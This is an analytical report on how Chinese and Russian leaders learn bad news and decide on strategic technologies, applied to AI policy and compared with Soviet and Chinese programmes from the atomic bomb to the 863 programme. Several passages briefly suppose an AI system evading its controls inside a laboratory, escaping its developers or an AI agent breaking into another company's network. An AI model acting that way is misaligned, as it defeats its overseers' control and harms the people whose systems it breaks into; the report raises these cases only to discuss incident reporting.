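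Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported that, a month into the war in Ukraine, American officials said Putin's advisers were too scared to tell him how badly his army was doing or how much sanctions were hurting the economy. *Putin's massive Ukraine blind spot* (Axios, 2022) reports that the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, agreed that the advisers were afraid but said the extent of the misjudgments "must be crystal clear to the regime". The Kremlin rejected the claims, and The Moscow Times (2022) noted that nobody could independently confirm them. The American and British governments also had an interest in embarrassing Putin.

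Russian troops soon withdrew from around Kyiv, but Putin continued the war. In August 2026 he reportedly cleared time to meet the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, who had come to Moscow to argue that Russia's military and economic position was getting worse. Putin dropped the meeting after a briefing on Ratcliffe's message, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026). The story comes from a single anonymous source. If it is true, Putin knew Ratcliffe's message and chose not to discuss it with him.

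### Zero-COVID

Zero-COVID kept deaths low in 2020 and 2021, but the Omicron variant, which spread much more easily, made the policy far harder to sustain in 2022. Zhong Nanshan, China's best-known respiratory specialist, wrote that April that the country could not pursue the policy in the long run, and the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable in May. Chinese censors removed both statements from the internet.

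Local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak but rarely over the harm done by a lockdown, so they had good reason to overdo the controls and little reason to report that harm. Patel recalled that workers even scrubbed airport runways, and asked Shih why nobody had corrected the policy. Shih replied that expert knowledge does reach the top through many channels, and blamed the failure on the party's wish to protect its power. There is no public record of the leaders' discussions to test his explanation.

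The Chinese government relaxed some Covid rules on 11 November 2022, but outbreaks kept growing. On 24 November a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for trapping the victims, and crowds protested in several cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. People who had kept their opinions private could now see how many others shared them. On 7 December the government dropped most of the controls.

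By then only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The government later reported about 60,000 COVID-related deaths in hospitals over five weeks, and some outside estimates of the total exceed a million. An earlier decision to reopen would have left months to vaccinate the elderly, but the government changed course when it could no longer hide the spread of the virus and the size of the crowds.

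### Channels for bad news

Authoritarian rulers know they have an information problem. Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out that even the most personalist dictators need to follow events in their country to stay in power. China's party leaders get confidential reports from state journalists, petitions from citizens and findings from inspection teams that Beijing sends to the provinces. Experts also brief them in person, and people who have lectured to the Politburo told Shih that the questions afterwards are unscripted. Rulers elsewhere can learn something from partly competitive elections.

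These channels work unevenly. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen studied internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and senior officials. They found that the agency systematically left out citizens' complaints of corruption when these implicated lower officials or people connected to them. Although the complaints were already public on the internet, they did not reach the officials who should have acted on them.

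Leaders get more accurate information when it doesn't pass through local officials. When China automated its air-pollution monitors, reported levels of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, according to a 2022 study by Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Officials had presumably been understating it for years.

Information is also filtered close to the top. Shih told Patel that from 2013 Ding Xuexiang, now a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, helped run Xi's personal office and handled what reached Xi's desk. Shih added that officials who stall on something Xi wants risk a purge. So an expert might safely tell Xi a fact he didn't know, but would find it much harder to tell him that a policy he had chosen was failing.

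### What would reach a leader about AI

Public benchmarks and foreign releases bypass most of this. Anyone in Beijing can use a new American model or look up its scores, so a manager can't easily claim that a Chinese laboratory is ahead when it isn't. Aides can still choose a flattering test, and developers can tune a model to score well on public benchmarks. But a leader who wants to can find out roughly how far behind China is.

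A rival's secret work is harder to judge. If an American laboratory had a much stronger unreleased model, Chinese leaders would have to rely on their intelligence services. Officers ordered to look for signs that a rival was close to AGI would probably find some, as the KGB's officers found signs of war.

Failures and safety incidents at home are the easiest to hide from leaders. If an AI system evaded its controls inside a Chinese laboratory, engineers would know first, and their managers might fear punishment for the incident or for delaying a national priority. Engineers who privately thought the system unsafe might each assume that their colleagues disagreed. But the party fears that someone will use AI to usurp its power, which gives security officials a reason to report such incidents. A second agency with its own access to the laboratory would also help leaders find out, provided its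 officials didn't depend on the same managers.

The earlier example shows how concealment delays a change of policy. Suppose the leader gets a report every quarter. If managers hide 80% of failures each time, the first bad report on a failing project takes 15 months to arrive on average, about twice the lag between Chinese and American models in late 2026. If they hide 10%, it takes a little over three months. In the 80% case, each good report makes the leader more confident that the project is healthy, and after a year of good reports that confidence reaches 71%. The first bad report cuts it to zero, because in this example managers never report a healthy project as failing. Real managers who had hidden a failure once would probably hide it again, so the delay could be longer.

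Leaders are therefore more likely to change policy late and suddenly than gradually when only insiders can see the problem, as with a safety failure or a stalled secret project. They are more likely to adjust gradually to a foreign lead that they can follow through public information. The end of zero-COVID best fits the pattern of late, sudden change, although the government eased some restrictions before the policy collapsed. A leader may also learn of a mistake and carry on, as Putin's conduct of the war suggests. If a government moved its best AI work into a secret laboratory, its leaders would also lose the outside tests that now let them check what managers tell them.

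## Who decides in China, and how?

Xi Jinping makes the final decision on any technology policy he takes an interest in. But he chooses among options that officials have prepared for him, and ministries, provinces and companies then have to carry out the decision. Specialists disagree about how much influence these officials and organizations still have.

### The main bodies

China's Communist Party sets policy and the government carries it out, although many senior officials hold posts in both. These bodies matter most for AI:

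| Body | What it is | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | The party's top leaders, 24 of them as of 2022 | Endorses major policy and holds study sessions |
| Politburo Standing Committee | Xi and six other Politburo members | Can settle any question |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | A party commission dating from 2023 | Coordinates research and the drive for self-reliance |
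| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | A party commission that Xi chairs | Oversees policy on the internet, data and online content |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The planning ministry | Plans investment, including data centres |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | The industry ministry | Supports chip and software firms and judges their technology |
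| Ministry of Science and Technology | The science ministry | Runs research programmes |
| Ministry of State Security | The main civilian intelligence service | Watches for foreign and domestic threats |

A leading group or commission is a party body in which senior officials coordinate a policy area across ministries. Its members have other jobs, so a permanent office does most of the work between meetings. The science ministry provides the science commission's office. The cyberspace commission's office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, are the same body under two names. Both commissions therefore depend on agencies with their own interests.

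The Standing Committee's meetings are largely secret, and outsiders often track its members through their public appearances. *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), published by Tracking People's Daily, lists the leaders who attended a funeral in March 2026, including all seven men who had joined or stayed on the committee in 2022.

### From proposal to policy

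No outsider has a full record of how a major AI decision was made, but specialists have described most of the steps. Suppose the government were considering a rule requiring AI laboratories to report serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network. Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China and the United States would each need such a rule before they could warn each other about these incidents.

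The idea would probably come from academics. Some have good access to the leadership. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, has lectured to the Politburo three times. The Cyberspace Administration of China would be the obvious agency to write a draft, since it already makes companies register their algorithms. Other ministries would then comment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology might want a lighter burden on companies, for example, and the Ministry of State Security might want the reports sent to its own officers.

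If the agencies couldn't agree, the dispute could go to the cyberspace commission. Shih told Patel that before such meetings Xi gets a briefing book that explains the subject and sets out the policy options, and he has to pick one, sometimes after consulting other people. Shih estimates that Xi and his colleagues hold policy meetings on about 270 days a year, so Xi can't study every subject closely. The officials who write the briefing book have a good deal of influence, because Xi is unlikely to choose an option they left out.

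The rule would then go to companies and local regulators. Local governments do about 85% of government spending in China, so most national policies depend on them. Shih said Beijing keeps control by attaching conditions to its grants to local governments. It also assigns them tasks without funding and authorises them to borrow instead.

### Bargaining among agencies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy decisions, including the long dispute over the Three Gorges Dam, in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that authority below the top leaders was divided. Ministries and provinces had the same formal rank, so none could give orders to another, and a project needed the agreement of everyone who could block it. Policy usually came out of bargaining among them, and the top leaders often did little more than approve the compromise. This model became known as fragmented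 authoritarianism.

China's rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, are the best evidence that such bargaining continues. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the CAC published a strict draft in April 2023. It would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and output, which no company could have done. Scholars held meetings and published articles proposing specific changes. Technology companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had just released a chatbot. The final version, published in July, included many of the scholars' proposed changes.

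But the companies were pushing at a good moment, because ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the economy was weak, and the leadership was willing to give up some control to catch up. The same industry had fared much worse with the government between 2020 and 2022, when growth was stronger and many in the party thought China had largely caught up in AI. Regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. Companies seem to have had more influence over the details of AI policy than over whether the leadership favoured growth or control.

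Singer and Sheehan describe fierce competition among the ministries, but here too the winner was usually the agency whose work best matched the leadership's priorities at the time. The science ministry led in 2017, when the government published its national AI plan and wanted fast development. The CAC took over in 2020, once leaders worried more about what algorithms were showing people. After ChatGPT's release, the party wanted AI to help the economy, so it gave the NDRC a larger role.

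Provinces have more freedom in carrying out a policy than in choosing it. After the 2017 plan, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete for companies. Many already had the means for this, since governments in China had set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018. So local officials could help decide which companies got started, and where.

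### Centralisation under Xi

The rival model is personalist centralisation, in which Xi makes the important decisions himself and other officials try to work out what he wants. Shih's account explains how this could happen without any formal change to the party's highest bodies.

The Standing Committee used to make most of the big decisions. Its members formally held equal rank, debated policy, and sometimes overruled the party leader. Under Xi, most decisions moved to leading groups and commissions. The most senior member always leads, so Xi is in charge of any group he joins. One other member, such as the premier, may have similar rank. The rest are vice premiers, ministers and provincial governors, who Shih says would never debate a policy with Xi.

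A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose Xi favours a bad policy, and each colleague of equal rank independently has a 30% chance of objecting. In a Standing Committee with six such colleagues, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. In a leading group with one such colleague and a dozen juniors who stay silent, the chance is 30%.

The result depends even more on how afraid people are to object. If each colleague's chance of objecting fell to 5%, someone on the full committee would object only 26% of the time, slightly less often than someone in the leading group did before. Shih thinks even the one person of similar rank would not dare to disagree with Xi now. Xi also filled the Standing Committee with allies in 2022, so moving decisions back there probably wouldn't restore much debate. The leading groups may have helped Xi gain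 power, but they are no longer the main reason nobody contradicts him.

Shih's mechanism also applies only to disagreement in the meeting itself. Officials can still argue over a draft before it reaches Xi, as they did over the generative AI rules. Xi does not appear to have taken a personal position on the wording of those rules, which made it much safer to object. Shih says that Politburo members used to have some autonomy in their own policy areas but must now follow any preference Xi expresses.

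The bargaining model explains a lot about technical rules, subsidies and the division of work among ministries. The centralisation model is a better guide to choices that Xi would certainly make himself, such as whether to take over a laboratory or how to respond if an American company seemed close to AGI. Ministries could influence the options he was given, but they probably couldn't block his decision.

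### Study sessions

The party also brings outside experts to the Politburo for study sessions. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set up the present system after he became party leader in 2002. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says a typical session lasts two hours, most of it a lecture. Party staff choose the expert and revise the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals.

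Lecturers told Shih about unscripted questions, which make the sessions sound more open. He called the questioning "very scary" for a professor, and said that Xi's closing remarks become policy. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks the sessions mostly announce views Xi already holds.

These accounts are largely compatible, since a rehearsed lecture can still end with real questions. Outsiders can't tell whether an expert's answer has ever changed Xi's mind. The party publishes a summary of his remarks but no record of the questions, and staff who spend months on the lecture could easily draft most of his remarks in advance too.

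The sessions do influence officials. In Webster and Loke's collection of expert comments, *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Triolo says Xi uses the sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. In 2021, for example, MIIT quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The sessions' subjects are also a rough guide to Xi's priorities. According to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have covered technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

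The Politburo has held two study sessions specifically on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. The ChinaTalk contributor suggests that staff may have begun preparing the second in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models were attracting worldwide attention. If so, it took about three months to organise. A study session would be far too slow for an emergency, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control, so Xi would have to rely on whichever officials and experts could reach him quickly.

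### Who is in charge of AI?

Ding Xuexiang comes closest to holding the AI portfolio. Patel introduced him as the person who would oversee any large Chinese AI project, because he runs the Central Science and Technology Commission. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) confirms that he was the commission's director in January 2026 and a member of the Standing Committee. He is also a vice premier, and in April he used the main speech at a technology conference in Fuzhou to call for self-reliance in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

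Shih also said that Ding had run the office of the cyberspace commission since 2022. This seems to be a mistake, because that office is the CAC, and its director when Shih spoke in 2025 was Zhuang Rongwen. Ding may still have a senior place on the commission, which doesn't publish a full list of members. Shih expected the commission to handle AGI because he thought the party cares most about security. If Ding doesn't run its office, then responsibility for AI is more divided than Shih suggested. Ding coordinates research, while the CAC regulates what companies offer to the public and answers to a commission under Xi. A very large project would also need the officials who control investment, unless Xi gave Ding authority over them.

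Ding trained as an engineer in metal forging and spent decades in Shanghai, where he worked directly for Xi for only one year. Shih couldn't find out why Xi trusts Ding so much, but guesses that Ding sent Xi information about other leaders in the city, which was a stronghold of the former president Jiang Zemin. Shih still ranks Ding in the top quarter of Politburo members he would want in charge of AI.

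Cai Qi became director of the party's General Office in March 2023, a job Ding had held before him. Shengyu Wang, a researcher at the Asia Society, told The Indian Express (*‘Chief of Staff’ to Xi Jinping, who shook hands with Trump*) that Cai manages Xi's schedule, oversees the circulation of documents and organises major meetings. Cai can therefore affect which AI papers Xi sees and how soon, even though he has no obvious responsibility for AI policy.

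Cai also attended Xi's meetings with President Trump in South Korea in 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. A chief of staff would normally attend such meetings, so his presence is poor evidence that he runs the AI talks with Washington. Public accounts suggest that He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade negotiations with the United States, runs them. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed a system for reporting AI incidents after meeting He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Donald Trump și Xi Jinping se întâlnesc*. China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports.

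At the previous talks, in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side instead, with support from the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The move to the trade team could mean that Chinese leaders now see AI safety as something to bargain over along with tariffs and chips, or it may only reflect whom the Americans sent. The White House and the State Department led the American side in 2024. Two people briefed on the plans for 2026 told Reuters that Bessent would lead it this time (Chen, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), and He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart on trade.

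Even specialists have trouble following these arrangements. Shortly before the September talks, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said a dialogue before the Washington summit looked "entirely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). The article also reports that China's minister of state security had just published a warning about runaway AI. Security officials evidently want a say in AI policy too, though their part in the talks is unclear.

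### Purges and the next party congress

Xi has continued to remove senior people, including some he promoted. Shih told Patel that Xi cultivated army officers for years as a local official in Fujian province, gave several of them important commands after he took power, and has lately purged some of them. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a general who sat on the Politburo. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the army and also a Politburo member.

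These purges could mean that Xi is strong enough to remove anyone, or that he found disloyalty close to him and felt less secure. Either way, other officials have learned that a long connection with Xi won't protect them, which gives them another reason not to contradict him. The purges have hit the army hardest, and Ding, Cai and He Lifeng were all still in office in mid-2026.

The next party congress, due in the autumn of 2027, could change who handles AI. The congress elects a new Central Committee, which formally elects the Politburo and its Standing Committee, although senior leaders settle the names beforehand. Xi will be 74 and has no obvious successor. Under an informal rule that his predecessors usually followed, leaders who are 68 or older at a congress retire. Cai will be 71 and He Lifeng 72, so both would have to retire, while Ding will be 65 and could stay. But in 2022 Xi took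 a third term at 69 and kept several other people past the usual age.

Until the new leaders are in place, officials who hope for promotion have extra reason to report progress in AI and to avoid blame for an accident. The congress might also put new people in charge of AI research, the talks with Washington and the flow of papers to Xi at about the same time. They would have to learn their jobs while AI was changing quickly, and Xi would be the only leader who had overseen AI policy since the 2017 plan.

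## How did authoritarian governments decide on earlier strategic technologies?

The record is better for older technologies. Historians have documents, memoirs and interviews about Soviet and Chinese decisions on technologies that leaders thought could shift the balance of power. Six of those decisions, from 1942 to 1986, give some idea of what prompts a big national programme and who can stop one.

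### The Soviet atomic bomb

The German invasion of June 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research. Soviet spies then obtained the Maud Report, a secret British study which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, a British official, almost certainly supplied the report, according to The New York Review of Books' summary of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. The Soviets also had intelligence about a German project. In September 1942, with the German army deep inside the country, Stalin authorised new research to find out whether a bomb would work, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

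The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History estimates that the wartime Soviet project had about twenty physicists and a small staff. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, knew from spies' reports how far the Americans had got. Stalin had the essential facts too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, reported that the Americans planned a test for 10 July 1945 and would use the bomb on Japan if the test worked. But neither Stalin nor his closest colleagues understood how much the bomb would soon matter, according to an account of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Nobody had hidden the news from them, whereas Chinese officials hid the damage done by zero-COVID from their leaders.

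Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee to supervise all work on atomic energy. Its chairman was Lavrentiy Beria, who also oversaw the secret police. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists, and most of the others came from the party leadership, the security services and heavy industry. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

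*The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study of Russian publications on the project, credits this speed to strong pre-war physics and to a planned economy that could concentrate money, people and materials on one goal. But the Soviets already knew that a bomb would work, and they largely copied the American design.

The small start in 1942 was not obviously a mistake. A large project would have taken people and materials from a war the Soviet Union was in danger of losing, and it had little chance of producing a bomb before the war ended. The neglect is harder to defend by the spring of 1945, when victory was certain and the reports from America were specific.

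### China's decision to build a bomb

In 1954 Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to share nuclear weapons secrets. Khrushchev refused, saying China lacked the science and industry for such a project, but promised to help with civilian nuclear work, according to Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program*. Around the same time, China began shelling islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, and the United States considered using nuclear weapons to defend them. This threat was critical in convincing Mao that China needed its own bomb, according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*. That article names John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) as the main account in English.

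On 15 January 1955, Mao called together a small group of senior leaders. The physicist Qian Sanqiang explained what a nuclear explosion would require and showed them how a Geiger counter detects uranium ore. By the end of the meeting, Mao had approved a major research effort, according to EBSCO's *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb*. Two weeks later, Premier Zhou Enlai told the cabinet that China was far behind in atomic energy and would need Soviet help to catch up (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955).

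The Soviets helped for a few years, including with uranium enrichment and warhead design, according to the Wilson Center. Their help began to decline after China shelled one of the islands again in the summer of 1958, which surprised Moscow. Khrushchev then decided not to send a model bomb he had promised. China continued alone, even through the famine of 1959 to 1961, and tested a bomb in October 1964, nearly ten years after Mao's meeting.

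A single ministry, under the cover name Second Ministry of Machine Building, ran China's nuclear weapons project. In 1960, its leaders gave work on a hydrogen bomb to a separate group at another institute so that it wouldn't distract the people designing the atomic bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic test.

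### Why Brezhnev's Politburo refused a computer network

Viktor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist, wanted to run the planned economy through a national computer network, which he called the All-State Automated System (OGAS in its Russian initials). The state would still have planned production, but computers would have modelled the results and sped up the planners' decisions.

Glushkov took the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. Benjamin Peters, the main historian of the project, presents the proposal as a response to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the United States had launched the year before (*The Soviet InterNyet*, published by CIRSD, a Serbian think tank). But Soviet scientists had been promoting computers for economic management since at least 1961 (Gerovitch 2015, *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*). ARPANET was a new argument for an old plan, and a weak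 one at the time, because the American network linked only about a dozen sites.

Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles and predicted a fivefold return on the first 15 years of investment, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The New East Digital Archive reports that Brezhnev and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had promised to back him, but Peters writes that neither attended the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the network because the Central Statistical Administration would have run it, which he saw as a threat to his own ministry's authority.

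The Politburo turned down the full network, and the party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local computer systems. The Five-Year Plan that followed in November left out even the congress's emphasis on computers. RAND noted that by then Glushkov himself was saying a national network was premature.

Bureaucratic rivalry may not be the whole explanation. A finance minister has good reason to refuse 100 billion rubles for an untested system, whether or not it threatens him. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* notes that the network was complex and rigid, so it might have worked badly. The meeting also came after party and government agencies had debated and revised the proposals throughout the 1960s (Gerovitch 2008). That process looks much like the bargaining that Lieberthal and Oksenberg later found in Chinese energy policy.

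### Why the same leaders approved biological weapons

About a year after it rejected OGAS, the same leadership approved a vast secret programme to make biological weapons with genetic engineering. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971 and then helped to write it, without the on-site inspections Britain had wanted. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the party's Central Committee approved the new programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated the treaty from 1975, when it took effect.

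The idea came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that he mainly wanted to keep Soviet biology from falling further behind the West, and saw the army as the quickest way to get money. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential backer.

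His ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran an older biological weapons programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Smirnov could now answer them by pointing to genetic engineering. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the generals, but once officials knew he favoured something, they stopped questioning it.

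Soviet leaders had good evidence that the American programme was over, since journalists had watched the destruction of the weapons. But the KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were continuing in secret, and military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win money for new weapons. American agencies made this worse until mid-1971 by using a double agent to pass the Soviets false reports of a hidden programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their joint history that such reports may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg later concluded that the false reports did not affect the decision to break the treaty. Both could be true, because the reports might have led a government that had already decided to cheat to make more anthrax.

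A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, alongside laboratories in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. The programme had 40 to 50 sites but produced surprisingly little for its size. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but the stockpile still contained only unmodified bacteria and viruses. Soviet bombers could deliver these to Alaska but not to the rest of the mainland United States.

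The programme also became very hard to stop. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, while his officers routinely lied to him about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but left the same officers in charge.

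There is little evidence about the original decision, because the documents are still secret and the witnesses were mostly scientists without the clearance to know what the leaders had said. Zilinskas can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. The story that Ovchinnikov wrote a memorandum proposing the programme comes from a defector who never read it.

Still, Ovchinnikov offered the generals a new weapon, while Glushkov's plan for OGAS would have taken work and authority away from the finance ministry. Neither man had much proof that his project would succeed.

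### Two responses to Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars, led to new research programmes in the Soviet Union and China.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior party adviser on the defence industry. At first neither the politicians nor the generals grasped how large SDI would be. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov reported that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still asked for a matching programme, and the leadership approved one on 15 July 1985, 28 months after Reagan's speech proposing SDI.

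Much of the package was old, including Skif, a project for an anti-satellite laser in space that dated from 1976, and an anti-missile system for Moscow that the government had first approved in 1978. One of the package's two halves also covered nearly every Soviet space project of the time, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry bundled these projects together to get more reliable funding. The government committed only to research, aiming to be ready to build a defence by 1995 if it needed one.

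Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, but in 1985 they had no alternative to offer. Two days after Gorbachev's summit with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. By July 1987 the army and industry had produced an alternative plan that relied on cheaper and more familiar methods, such as decoys, missiles with a shorter launch phase and weapons to destroy American satellites.

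Skif meanwhile lost its support. The Politburo approved the launch of a mock-up in May 1987 only at the last moment, after officials had cancelled its weapons-related experiments to avoid harming the arms talks. A software error kept the mock-up from reaching orbit, and work on the next one had stopped by September.

Podvig finds little support in the documents for the popular account that SDI helped bankrupt the Soviet Union by forcing it into a race it could not afford. The most expensive Soviet projects were already under way before Reagan's speech, and most of the new ones never got beyond research on paper.

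Chinese space engineers discussed the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and the future of their industry at a symposium in Hebei province, where the rocket scientist Ren Xinmin argued that China needed a crewed space programme and a space station, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. In March 1986 four prominent scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's top leader, urging him to invest in strategic technologies. Deng approved the idea within days, and it became the 863 programme, named after the year and month of the letter.

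*National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, an official history from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution" for the program. A government has obvious reasons to credit its leaders. But writing directly to Deng did help the scientists, because no ministry could hold up the letter. Working out a detailed plan took most of the rest of the year.

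The programme is famous, but its budget was small. *Program 863* puts it at about 11 billion yuan over three five-year plans, or a little over 700 million a year. The same account lists the Loongson computer processors, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Shenzhou spacecraft among the programme's results, although the crewed space programme later had a large budget of its own. The 863 programme trained people and started industries, but 40 years later Chinese AI laboratories still depend on American chips.

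### The six decisions compared

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | What they knew | Speed | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Intelligence reports, then Hiroshima | Stalin | A lot about the American project, but not how much it mattered | Small start in 1942, full effort two weeks after Hiroshima | Special Committee under Beria | First test in 1949 |
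| Chinese atomic bomb, 1955 | American nuclear threats over Taiwan | Mao and a few senior leaders | That China was far behind and needed Soviet help | Months after the crisis began | One ministry | First test in 1964 |
| OGAS, 1970 | ARPANET, added to an older plan | Politburo, with the finance minister opposed | Glushkov's own forecasts of cost and savings | About ten years of debate | Separate local systems | No national network |
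| Soviet biological weapons, 1971 | Genetic engineering and distrust of the United States | Brezhnev and the General Staff | False or exaggerated reports of American work | Up to two years | Biopreparat and three ministries, in secret | Large programme, with no modified strains in the stockpile by 1990 |
| Soviet response to SDI, 1985 | Reagan's speech | Party and government leaders, on the industry's proposal | That laser weapons were unlikely before 2000 | 28 months | Two ministries | Mostly research, then plans for cheaper countermeasures |
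| 863 programme, 1986 | SDI and the scientists' letter | Deng | Advice from four senior scientists | Days after the letter, three years after Reagan's speech | State funding for research in several fields | Processors, supercomputers and space technology |

The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest example of a government that was slow to pay attention before a shock and mobilised quickly after it. China's bomb roughly fits the pattern. The other four cases fit poorly. No single event explains the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew just as the United States was ending its own. The Soviet leadership took more than two years to respond to Reagan's missile defence programme and soon lost interest in matching it. Deng acted quickly only if the delay is measured from the scientists' letter, and he approved a modest research programme.

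Democracies have followed this pattern too. President Roosevelt learned of the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939, but the American project stayed small for two years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States created two new agencies within a year, one of which later built ARPANET. Leaders of all kinds tend to underrate a technology until someone demonstrates it, though authoritarian leaders may be able to move more people and money once they decide to act, as Stalin did.

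There is better evidence that agencies and scientists use a foreign threat to get money for what they already want. They did this with the biological weapons, the Soviet response to SDI and the 863 programme, and Glushkov tried it without success. Expert doubts did little to stop the Soviet response to SDI. A Chinese ministry or laboratory that wants more money for AI today has the same reason to stress the American lead, and perhaps to exaggerate it. Unlike the bias in the KGB's RYaN reports, this bias starts with subordinates, so a leader who asked neutral questions would still get slanted answers.

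OGAS is the main evidence that ministries block whatever threatens their authority. In other disputes the objectors lost. Smirnov overcame the officers who thought his weapons useless, and in 1989 and 1990 the defence industry defeated several attempts by the Foreign Ministry to cancel an anti-satellite weapon. In opposing OGAS, it helped Garbuzov that Brezhnev led a group of powerful colleagues and was not there to defend the plan. In China today, a minister is likely to win this kind of dispute only where Xi has expressed no preference, such as over which ministry should hold government data.

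### How AI differs from the bomb

The race for AGI resembles the race for the atomic bomb in a few ways. A lead in either might bring great military power, and a country that is behind can learn from the one ahead. But the two races also differ in ways that affect how a leader would decide.

It is clear when a project to build a bomb has succeeded. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that a bomb could be built, and four years later he knew that his scientists had built one. AGI has no agreed test, so a rival could pass an important threshold without anyone in Beijing noticing, and a leader could fund AI for a decade without reaching a clear end point. Shocks from AI are also likely to be smaller and more frequent. ChatGPT's release helped to loosen China's AI rules, but it led to nothing like the committee that Beria ran to build the Soviet bomb.

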